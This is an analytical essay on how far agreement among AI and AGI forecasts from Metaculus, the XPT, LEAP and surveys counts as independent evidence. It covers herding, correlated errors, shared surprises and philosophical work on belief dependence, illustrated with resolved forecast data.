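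The last row is the most surprising because the crowd of 100 is barely better than the first ten, even though everyone in it acts reasonably. The displayed figure represents ten people and each newcomer is one more, so the best weight for a newcomer to give the figure is ten-elevenths. This isn't herding in the strict sense, since nobody moves further than the information warrants. A display that updates after every forecast does less harm because it includes some of what each newcomer knows.

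The same thing can happen between sources. Suppose the crowd in the middle row is a platform, and 60 different people on a panel each see its final figure. If they ignore it, the panel's average has a typical error of 0.77 years, unrelated to the platform's. If they give it a weight of one-half, the panel's error falls to 0.67 years, but its correlation with the platform's error rises to 0.81. The typical gap between the two sources also halves, from 1.3 years to 0.7. A reader would see a better panel forecast and closer agreement, but the sources would agree largely because the panelists had used the platform's figure.

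### How much herding there is on Metaculus

Critics of Metaculus have long suspected that users enter forecasts close to the median to collect points with little effort. One user tested this on resolved yes-or-no questions that ran for less than a year. If newcomers copied the median, forecasts should bunch together as more people joined, so the user measured the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts.

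The range hardly changed, averaging 22 percentage points when a question had four forecasters and 21 points when it had eight, 16 or 32. The median kept moving, by an average of about 7 points as the number of forecasters grew from 16 to 32. The direction of one move didn't predict the direction of the next, though it might have if people were following a trend.

These figures rule out heavy copying fairly convincingly. If half of the people who joined between the eighth forecaster and the thirty-second had entered the exact median, and the other forecasts followed a normal distribution, the range would have shrunk from 21 points to about 8. If only a tenth had done so, it would have shrunk to about 19, a change small enough to miss in noisy data. The test also can't detect copying that was equally common from the start. In a later discussion of the analysis, someone reported that users choose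 the exact median more often than their preference for multiples of five would explain, which suggests that some copying occurs.

The analysis covered short-term questions, on which people can follow the news and expect a score within months. Copying could be more common on questions about AGI, where a user may have little to go on except the crowd's answer and may wait decades for a score. I know of no test that shows whether it is.

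### Four months of argument in the XPT

Seeing other people's forecasts does not always make people agree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters had months to argue, but neither group changed its forecasts much. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about eight times the median superforecaster's figure.

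Even modest persuasion would have been visible. If two groups' forecasts started a factor of eight apart, and each group moved a tenth of the way towards the other on a logarithmic scale in each of the two stages that brought them into contact, the forecasts would finish less than a factor of four apart. The XPT's participants evidently gave the other side's forecasts very little weight, far less than the students in Zurich gave to their classmates' guesses.

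One likely reason is that the students knew they were guessing. People who have thought about extinction for years, or who have a long record of being right about geopolitics, have less reason to defer to a stranger, and no result will come in time to prove either side wrong. A forecaster with no settled view on a mathematics benchmark may be much easier to sway. The XPT is therefore good evidence that seeing other people's forecasts does not always produce agreement on questions where people hold firm views, but weaker evidence about other questions.

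The lack of movement also makes the remaining disagreement more informative. Differences in how the two groups judged the same arguments are a better explanation for it than the superforecasters never having heard the case for AI risk, which was plausible before the tournament but is much less so after it.

But a group's median can stay stable even when its members influence one another's forecasts. Suppose five teammates start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2 and 5 percent, and after a month of discussion they are at 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 percent. The median is 0.4 percent both times, but the highest forecast falls from 50 times the lowest to about three times. To find out whether the XPT made superforecasters' forecasts more alike, one would have to compare their spread before and after the discussions.

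## Whether the sources make the same errors

Resolved questions are the most direct way to find out whether two sources make the same errors. Two sources are conditionally independent if their forecasts are unrelated once the outcome is taken into account. Until a question resolves, nobody can tell whether the sources agree because they share an error or because they are both right.

Ideally, every source would answer identically worded questions on the same day, and someone would compare their errors once the answers were known. The comparison would include the direction of each error, because two sources that are each ten points off have made the same error only if both were too high or both were too low.

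### Two sources and five questions

Suppose sources A and B forecast the best score that any AI system will reach on five tests by the end of the year.

| Test | A's forecast | B's forecast | Actual score | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 53 | 50 | +4 | +3 |
| 2 | 58 | 65 | 62 | −4 | +3 |
| 3 | 37 | 32 | 35 | +2 | −3 |
| 4 | 69 | 68 | 71 | −2 | −3 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 80 | −30 | −25 |

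On the first four tests, A's and B's forecasts have a correlation of 0.96, but their errors have a correlation of exactly zero. The forecasts agreed because both A and B could tell the harder tests from the easier ones, not because one copied the other.

Adding the fifth test raises the correlation between A's and B's errors from 0 to 0.94. A laboratory could have released something that nobody outside it had foreseen, or A and B could have shared a mistaken belief about that test, and the table is consistent with both explanations.

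Measuring the correlation between the sources' errors precisely would take many more questions. If the true correlation is 0.5, a sample of 38 unrelated questions gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Across that interval, three sources could be equivalent to between 1.2 and 2.1 independent ones. One new model can settle several AI questions at once, so the questions are rarely unrelated and the real uncertainty is larger.

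### The first 38 results from the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how participants did on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

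Equal scores don't show that two groups made the same errors. If each group got ten questions badly wrong, those could be the same ten questions or two entirely different sets. Results on individual questions are more informative, and those on AI included three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

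| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, but they overestimated two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

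The groups missed in the same direction on all six questions. But FRI singled out these misses because they were striking, and misses in opposite directions would have been less likely to stand out, so the six can't be used to estimate how often the groups err together. They do suggest that a common community doesn't fully explain the shared errors, since ties to effective altruism were far more common among the experts than among the superforecasters.

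The two groups' errors differed in size. The experts gave the AI results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they were further off on both climate technologies. They expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields. Different specialists answered in each field, so people who work on a technology may tend to expect more of it. This tendency may partly explain why the overall scores were so close, since it made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

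### LEAP forecasts that AI systems have already passed

LEAP began in 2025, but AI systems have already overtaken some of its forecasts. In the fourth wave, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, panelists predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 percent.

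FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but it cautioned that the benchmark's problems change over time. GPT-5.2's score comes from the problem set for the third quarter of 2025, and later models may score lower on newer sets, though the question will still resolve at 33 percent or more.

A second reason for caution, raised in a reader's comment under the article, is that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, whereas each of the four best earlier models had solved one. The median expert's forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems, so it was off by about three. A model that could solve 14 percent of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems is a small sample for judging a panel.

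The eighth wave is more useful for comparing groups. Panelists predicted how high METR's measure of task length, at 80 percent reliability, would be by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. During the survey, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median more than seven months before the end of 2026.

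If the final figure were six hours, the three medians would be too low by 2.6, 2.5 and 3.0 hours, so groups that FRI recruited in quite different ways would have made nearly the same error. All three medians are also between 2 and 2.4 times the 1.5-hour baseline that FRI gave everyone, and many people may have reached their answers by multiplying that baseline.

### Metaculus on resolved AI questions

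Metaculus has the longest record on AI of any of these sources. Analysts usually score its yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

In a 2023 analysis of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 for the community prediction and 0.182 for its old forecast weighted by forecasters' track records. On 88 numerical questions, scored on a comparable scale, the community prediction got 0.096, compared with 0.172 for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an earlier Metaculus tournament with 100 AI questions, where the average Brier score was 0.146 on those that had resolved by then. The questions that resolve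 first may be easier than the rest.

Metaculus users evidently know something about AI, although their score of 0.207 isn't impressive. In the company's simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities would have scored worse nearly a quarter of the time. But squaring an error removes its sign, so we can't tell from these scores whether Metaculus errs in the same direction as other sources.

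*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines whether the tournament's forecasts were too high or too low. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. The forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall, because errors on different subjects cancelled out. Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

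The error on benchmark questions is in the same direction as the XPT's, even though the questions were different. The error about computing power is harder to interpret, because some of those questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto saw no obvious common cause behind the biggest misses. If he is right, they count as several pieces of evidence about Metaculus, rather than roughly one, as they would if a single new model had caused them all.

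### The shortage of matching questions

The closest thing to the ideal test on AI covers only two questions. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared forecasts made in the summer of 2022 of the best MATH and MMLU scores on June 30, 2023. The forecasts were his own, Metaculus' from the same day, and those of Hypermind, another forecasting platform, from four weeks later.

The sources missed by different amounts. On MMLU, the true score was far above the range that Hypermind's forecasters considered plausible, even though they had an extra month of information. Steinhardt's forecast was only a little low, and Metaculus was slightly more optimistic than he was. On MATH, where the best system reached 69.6 percent, Steinhardt's forecast was a little high, and Hypermind's range included that score.

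A forecaster for both Hypermind and the XPT suggested an explanation in the comments. As he remembered it, Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. It also displayed the current score, which may have led less informed forecasters to lower their forecasts towards it. If so, part of Hypermind's error came from its website, and a reader who also checked Metaculus could have corrected for it.

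The XPT's questions were about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt couldn't score its forecasts yet. He used Metaculus' newer forecast for 2024 in place of the actual outcome, so groups closer to Metaculus scored better. By this measure, he ranked the XPT's AI experts ahead of its superforecasters, and the actual results later supported that ranking.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's experiment as evidence that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark results. This would mean that the two groups' errors had diverged. However, the experiment didn't track the same researchers across both years. Steinhardt's first-year impression of experts came from hallway conversations, while the second-year experts entered formal forecasts for small rewards. He thinks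 selection and effort explain some of the difference.

Comparisons on other subjects are larger but still small. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* covers 64 yes-or-no questions that appeared on both platforms, many of them about the war in Ukraine. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107. The author didn't choose the questions at random, and the difference between the averages shows only which platform was more accurate. Measuring dependence would require comparing the errors question by question, separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which would leave at most 32 questions in the smaller group.

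Another team, quoted in an archive of Astral Codex Ten posts under the heading *Good Judgment*, searched six platforms for good geopolitical questions about 2024 that had attracted large crowds, and found 55. Even fewer must have been worded identically on several platforms. In another post in the archive, the blog's author couldn't tell whether Metaculus had really outperformed the superforecasters or had just worded its questions differently.

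### When everyone is surprised

In July 2022, a language model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7 percent to 50 percent. Forecasters in the first year of Steinhardt's experiment had expected 12.7 percent. Almost any reasonable person relying on public information would have forecast far too low a score, whatever platform they used and whoever they knew. On this view, a shared miss shows only that the event was surprising, not how the forecasters think.

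The arithmetic supports the objection. Each source's error is the sum of a surprise, which nobody could have foreseen from the available evidence, and a mistake of judgement. If the surprise is typically six points and the mistake four, and the sources' mistakes are unrelated, the variance of each source's error is 36 + 16, or 52, of which 36 is common to all of them. The errors then have a correlation of 36/52, or 0.69, even though no source influenced another and they shared no bias.

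A high error correlation is therefore poor evidence of herding or of a community's influence. But the sources still aren't independent for a reader who wants to know what will happen, because averaging more of them doesn't remove the six-point surprise. For that reader, 0.69 is the right figure to put into the effective-number formula, whatever caused the correlation, and three such sources are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

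A series of misses also deserves less weight if the same surprise contributed to several of them. If the XPT's four AI results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If all four had depended entirely on the same developments, the chance could have been as high as 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The true figures are presumably somewhere in between, since improvements in the same kind of model contributed to all four results. The superforecasters still look too pessimistic, but their four misses are not four independent pieces of evidence against them.

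One way to judge whether a result was foreseeable is to look for people who foresaw it. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people, who forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

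| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

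Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. So people using public evidence could get quite close to that year's benchmark scores, which weakens the excuse that nobody could have known, but doesn't rule it out. People who always expect fast progress will look accurate in a year of fast progress, and these forecasters were answering different questions from the panelists in the XPT and LEAP.

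The revenue forecast shows how a shared error can have two causes. The survey gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, part of which was several months old. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent had applied the same growth to the correct figure, the forecast would have been about $21.8 billion. Epoch AI used the growth rates that respondents mentioned and got no more than $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains between a fifth and two-fifths of the error. Most of the rest came from growth that even these optimists hadn't expected.

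### What a trend line adds

Extending the existing trend gives a rough idea of what the evidence supported at the time. Suppose the best score on a test is 40 and has been rising by 10 points a year. Two sources predict 44 and 46 for next year, and the result is 65, so their predictions are 21 and 19 points too low. Extending the trend would have given 50, which is 15 points too low, so we can attribute 15 points of each miss to surprise. The remaining six and four points come from both sources expecting a slowdown that didn't happen, which is evidence of shared judgement.

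The test can also miss dependence. If both sources had extended the trend and forecast 50, neither would have departed from it, so the comparison would show no shared mistake of judgement, even though the two would amount to a single forecast.

In the XPT, individual participants beat neither of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the trend. Taking the median of each group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute reported weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

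However, this result covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change algorithm must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose by more than most people expected. A separate comparison for the AI questions would be more useful here.

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that some had not extended the trend, reasoning instead that the test was hard. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. Both are mistakes of judgement that people on other panels could easily make too.

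Trend lines can also fail, as a straight line through the early MATH scores would have missed Minerva's 50 percent by a wide margin. Still, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers, cites a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. It argues that AI progress has been regular enough for experts to use trends. Many of the survey's milestones were forecast to occur within ten years. That period has passed, so those forecasts could now be scored against both a trend line and the actual dates.

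### Errors about next year and errors about 2040

Sources that err independently on next year's benchmarks could still make similar errors in forecasts for 2040. Suppose two sources forecast an index of AI capability. Each has its own independent error, typically six points at any horizon, and they share a mistaken view of the growth rate that adds one point of error a year. At one year, the correlation between their errors is 1/(1 + 36), or 0.03, so a test on short-run questions would find almost no correlation. At 15 years, it is 225/(225 + 36), or 0.86.

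If the sources instead share the six-point error, perhaps because a new model surprises everyone, but each has its own mistaken growth rate, the correlation falls from 0.97 at one year to 0.14 at 15 years. This case is closer to the truth than the previous one if the sources' members disagree about the long-run course of AI rather than only about details.

Benchmark forecasts don't show whether the sources make the same errors about AGI. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect AGI late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly or that high scores mean little outside the test. Two people with these different reasons could make the same short-run errors and still differ by decades on AGI, or make opposite errors and agree on it. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later.

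Similarly, short-run accuracy in the XPT had almost no correlation with participants' views on the chance of catastrophe by 2100. A market's record close to resolution is also a poor guide to its distant forecasts. According to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a market that is a few days old and resolves a year later contains essentially no information beyond the share of such markets that resolve "yes".

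Superforecasters and experts have not differed in the same direction from one panel to the next. In the XPT, superforecasters expected less of AI than the experts did, but in LEAP's eighth wave their median year for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Neither of those dates can be scored yet.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, both groups will have erred in the same direction, the superforecasters by much more, but otherwise the result will hardly distinguish between them.

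## Whether agreement counts as corroboration

Too few AI questions have resolved to show how much the sources' errors overlap, and nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI. When several sources agree on an AGI forecast, a reader therefore has to look at how the sources work to judge how much their agreement supports it. The common arguments for and against treating agreement as corroboration are both overstated.

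### The two arguments

Suppose that three sources all forecast that AI will pass some milestone by 2040. The argument that they corroborate one another has three premises:

1. Each source is informative, in that it usually gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.
2. If AI were not going to pass this milestone by 2040, each source would probably have forecast something else.
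3. The sources' errors have no common cause.

If these premises are true, the three sources can be wrong together only by coincidence. The second premise matters because a source can do well on most questions and still give an answer to this one that doesn't depend on the facts. For example, its members might say "about 15 years" whenever anyone asks when AGI will arrive.

The opposing argument treats the three sources as one signal:

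1. The sources share members, backgrounds, evidence or each other's published forecasts.
2. If what they share is misleading, it will mislead all of them in the same direction.
3. A reader who knew one of the forecasts could therefore have predicted the other two, whether or not it was right.

If so, the other two forecasts add nothing.

The sources seem informative, at least about the near future, and some of the overlap between them is well documented. Their errors have at least one common cause, because nearly everyone who forecasts AI reads the same benchmark results. But a reader may not have been able to predict every forecast from any one of them, since people who share evidence can weigh it differently, and many also know things that the others don't. A source that shares some of the others' errors can still add information, and how much it adds depends on how likely it was to disagree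 with them if they were wrong.

### Agreement on a risk of 5 to 10 percent

In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter pointed out that Metaculus, Manifold and surveys all gave figures of 5 to 10 percent, and concluded that none of these methods was wildly flawed. Another replied that the agreement showed only that the methods were highly correlated, but accepted that they probably represented the average AI expert's view.

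Agreement between a platform and a survey can be strong evidence that both report the average expert's view. Suppose each has an independent one in five chance of being badly flawed, perhaps because of thin trading or a confusing question. A sound method gives the average expert's view, and a flawed one comes close to the other method's figure only one time in ten. Before anyone sees the figures, the chance that both methods are sound is 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), and the chance that at least one is flawed but they agree by luck is about 4 percent (0.36 × 0.1). If they agree, the chance that both are sound rises to 95 percent (0.64 / 0.676).

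So agreement can be good evidence that the methods are sound, but the calculation doesn't test whether the average expert is right. If experts in general worry too much or too little about AI, two sound methods will both reproduce the mistake.

Agreement also gives no support to the methods if they have the same flaw. Suppose there is a one in five chance that both samples consist mainly of people who already worry about AI, and that this would produce the same figure in each. The results would then agree whether or not the methods were sound, so the chance that the methods are sound would stay at 80 percent.

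The first commenter also cited a Metaculus finding that a crowd gets most of its benefit from the first ten or so forecasters, so a survey of ten random experts should do almost as well as a full market. Even if that is true, it doesn't make the experts and the market independent, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

### When a follower's agreement adds something

Philosophers have discussed the same problem in studying what we can learn from other people's testimony. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them.

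Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule. Suppose that an expert, X, asserts a claim and a second expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, Y always agrees with X, whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. The same is true if Y follows X only 80 or 40 percent of the time, as long as the figure is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement supports the claim only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right. This could happen if Y has evidence of his own, or if he examines X's reasons, looks for objections that X missed, and finds that they fail.

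A panelist may see that Metaculus gives an event a 60 percent chance and then enter 60 percent herself. If she would have entered about 60 whether or not the Metaculus forecast was sound, her answer adds no evidence for a reader who already knows that forecast. Her answer is some evidence, even though she started from the platform's number, if she looked for reasons the number might be wrong and would have changed her answer had she found one.

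Goldman doesn't think readers can assume by default that experts are independent. People in the same field are often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. He also warns that a bias can affect a whole field, which makes the number of experts who agree even harder to interpret.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. Coady gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts, and uses information cascades to show what he thinks is right about the principle. In a cascade, people answer in turn, and the later ones set aside what they know because the earlier answers seem to outweigh it. Our panelist might do the same after seeing Metaculus' number, much as Estimize's users gave less weight to their own knowledge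 when they saw earlier forecasts.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains Jennifer Lackey's objection that followers often choose whom to follow. A student who copies a classmate only after judging her reliable gives us some evidence that the classmate is reliable. Lackey distinguishes this from parroting, which she agrees adds nothing. Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* illustrates a related point of hers with two experts who rely on the same new book. Each expert's knowledge of the field helps support the belief, so hearing from both is better than hearing from one.

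Barnett accepts that the student's judgement of his classmate is evidence, but argues that his copying adds none. Once we know that he considers her reliable, it makes no difference to our evidence whether he copies her answer or misses the exam because he is ill. Similarly, a panelist who has studied Metaculus' record and decided to trust it gives readers a reason to trust Metaculus. Once they know that she trusts it, they learn nothing further when she repeats its forecast on a particular question.

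Barnett's examples also show how much agreement can be worth. Beth and Chad each answer five out of six logic problems correctly, and they give the same answer to one problem.

| How Chad reaches his answer | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| He copies Beth | 83% |
| He copies Beth but finds and corrects half of her mistakes | 91% |
| He works alone, and his mistakes are unrelated to hers | 96% |
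| He works alone, and they never get the same problem wrong | 100% |

If Beth gets ten of 12 problems right and Chad corrects one of her two mistakes, they agree on 11 answers, of which ten, or 91 percent, are right. Checking Beth's answers makes Chad more accurate than she is, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if he had worked alone.

Barnett also shows that one person can depend on another for some answers but not others. Suppose Chad copies Beth whenever she is 90 percent sure, and otherwise solves the problem himself. If both are 90 percent sure of an answer, his confidence adds nothing to hers, but if both are 80 percent sure, his confidence is further evidence. A panelist might likewise copy Metaculus on an unfamiliar benchmark but carefully work out her own answer to a question in her field. A single estimate of how much two sources depend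 on each other can therefore be wrong for a particular question.

A source can also depend on several others together. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be more reliable than any of them, but someone who already knows their answers learns nothing from hers. Likewise, a website's average of several AI forecasts adds nothing for a reader who has already seen them all.

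### People who have never met

Barnett counts two opinions as dependent if a reader who knew one could have predicted the other. Opinions can be dependent even when the people who hold them have had no contact. He imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken from its strut, using a rule that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody can misapply. If they all say "male", we should be 90 percent confident, the same as if only one of them had said it. If one other person, using a rule based on head movements that is also right 90 percent of the time, says "female", the odds are even.

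If she says "male" instead, and the two rules make errors independently, our confidence should rise to 98.8 percent (0.81 / 0.82). One person with a different method adds more than any number of extra people with the same one. Many forecasters date AI milestones by extending a trend. A Metaculus user, a LEAP panelist and a survey respondent who all extend the same line will arrive at similar dates even if they have never heard of one another.

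Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish between opinions that are independent given the truth and opinions that are independent given all their common causes. The second kind of independence is easier to justify because it holds as long as people don't influence one another. But it does little to help a reader who can't observe those causes judge whether the majority is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) groups common causes of votes into shared evidence, shared ways of thinking, and conditions unrelated to the question, such as noise or heat. Shared ways of thinking come from a common language, concepts and methods. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it leaves all these causes in place. Metaculus similarly hides the community prediction on new questions so that forecasters can't copy it, but they may have learned to think about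 AI from the same papers as the people who produced it.

When shared evidence is misleading, adding people can make the majority less reliable than one person. If each forecaster is right 40 percent of the time in such cases, the majority of 101 forecasters who judge the evidence separately will be right about 2 percent of the time.

### Asking for a second opinion

Forecasters who have seen a platform's number can still be useful to someone who has also seen it. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén uses the example of a doctor who gives a second opinion. The patient may want her to set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and judge from the symptoms and test results alone. Her report may then differ from what she believes, because her beliefs should take the first doctor's view into account.

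Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when they set aside each other's opinions. They can still learn from each other's arguments, as long as they assess those arguments for themselves.

A panelist who has seen a 60 percent forecast on Metaculus might put the chance at 45 percent if she ignores that forecast and 55 percent if she takes it into account. The 55 is her best forecast, but a reader who already has the Metaculus forecast and wants to know whether she supports it needs the 45. A survey could ask for both, but accuracy prizes on a single answer encourage people to give the 55. She may also find it hard to ignore the Metaculus forecast, so asking her before she has seen it would be safer.

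### Two forecasts of about 20 percent

LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters.

The medians match exactly mostly by luck. Suppose that forecasts in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that 60 superforecasters and 240 experts answered. Even if both groups came from the same population, their medians would typically differ by about 3.6 points and would be within 0.1 points of each other only about 2 percent of the time. Medians of 18 and 22 percent would have been nearly as good evidence that the groups agreed.

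The starting probability also affects how much weight the agreement deserves, as it did for the three sources that each gave 80 percent. Dan Mayland noted that the seven problems had existed for roughly 100 years on average and that mathematicians had solved one. That is about one solution per 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance of a solution to any of the other six in five years, or 30 problem-years, is roughly 4 percent before accounting for AI.

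From that starting point, a forecast of 20 percent multiplies the odds by about 5.6. If the two groups provide the same signal, the combined forecast is still 20 percent. It rises to about 31 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 58 percent if the groups are independent. A reader who mistakenly treats them as independent would consider a solution more likely than not, although the median in both groups was about 20 percent.

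The two groups differ in one important way, because FRI chose the experts for their work and the superforecasters for their forecasting records. But both read the same question and background notes, and could draw on the same public remark by the head of Google DeepMind. A combined figure close to 20 percent therefore seems much more reasonable than one close to 58 percent.

Groups with identical medians can also have different reasoning. If everyone in one group says 20 percent, and another group divides evenly among 5, 20 and 40 percent, both have a median of 20. Mayland suggested that some panelists might never have seen the DeepMind remark, and that others might have interpreted the question differently. The phrase "substantially assist" allows different interpretations, even though FRI said that five mathematicians would judge whether AI's contribution was essential. If the groups reached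 20 percent through different reasoning, their agreement is stronger evidence, but a reader would have to compare their written explanations to know whether they did.

### Two forecasts of AGI from one panel

In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Experts outnumbered superforecasters by more than five to one in LEAP's early waves, so a superforecaster answering this question has to guess what the experts will think. That would bring the two dates closer even if the groups had different views about AI.

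The experts' and superforecasters' views on another question have become more similar. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

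The superforecasters could have moved towards the experts' earlier answers, which FRI had published. But that wouldn't explain why the experts also raised their ratings. News about AI, which both groups would have seen, is a more likely cause of much of the change. Their closer agreement is therefore some evidence that the news pointed towards a larger impact, but neither group independently confirms the other's interpretation of it.

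By the spring of 2026, experts' and superforecasters' ratings were nearly identical. Experts put 35, 24 and 11 percent on levels 8, 9 and 10, and superforecasters put 34, 23 and 8.5 percent. The match doesn't by itself show that the groups depend on each other, because Barnett's test is based on what a reader could have predicted before learning what both groups concluded.

The two groups answer the same survey, but they also disagree on some questions, so they are not one signal on every question. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. About 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts.

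### AGI forecasts side by side

The LEAP forecasts look much less like a consensus when compared with forecasts from other sources. The figures for Metaculus, Samotsvety, the XPT and the AI Impacts survey come from 80,000 Hours.

| Source | When they answered | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2039 | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
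| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | – | 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | AI meets four conditions, including robotic abilities |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | about 2032 | 2047 | AI does every task better or more cheaply than humans |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | – | Metaculus' definition |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | about 2048 | – | Metaculus' definition |

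The sources define AGI differently, so a reader can't take agreement or disagreement among these dates at face value. On July 26, 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032, slightly earlier than before.

LEAP's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. If we treat the expert medians as one person's beliefs and remove that condition, the chance of AGI is 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). It would reach 50 percent around 2057, about 24 years after the Metaculus median.

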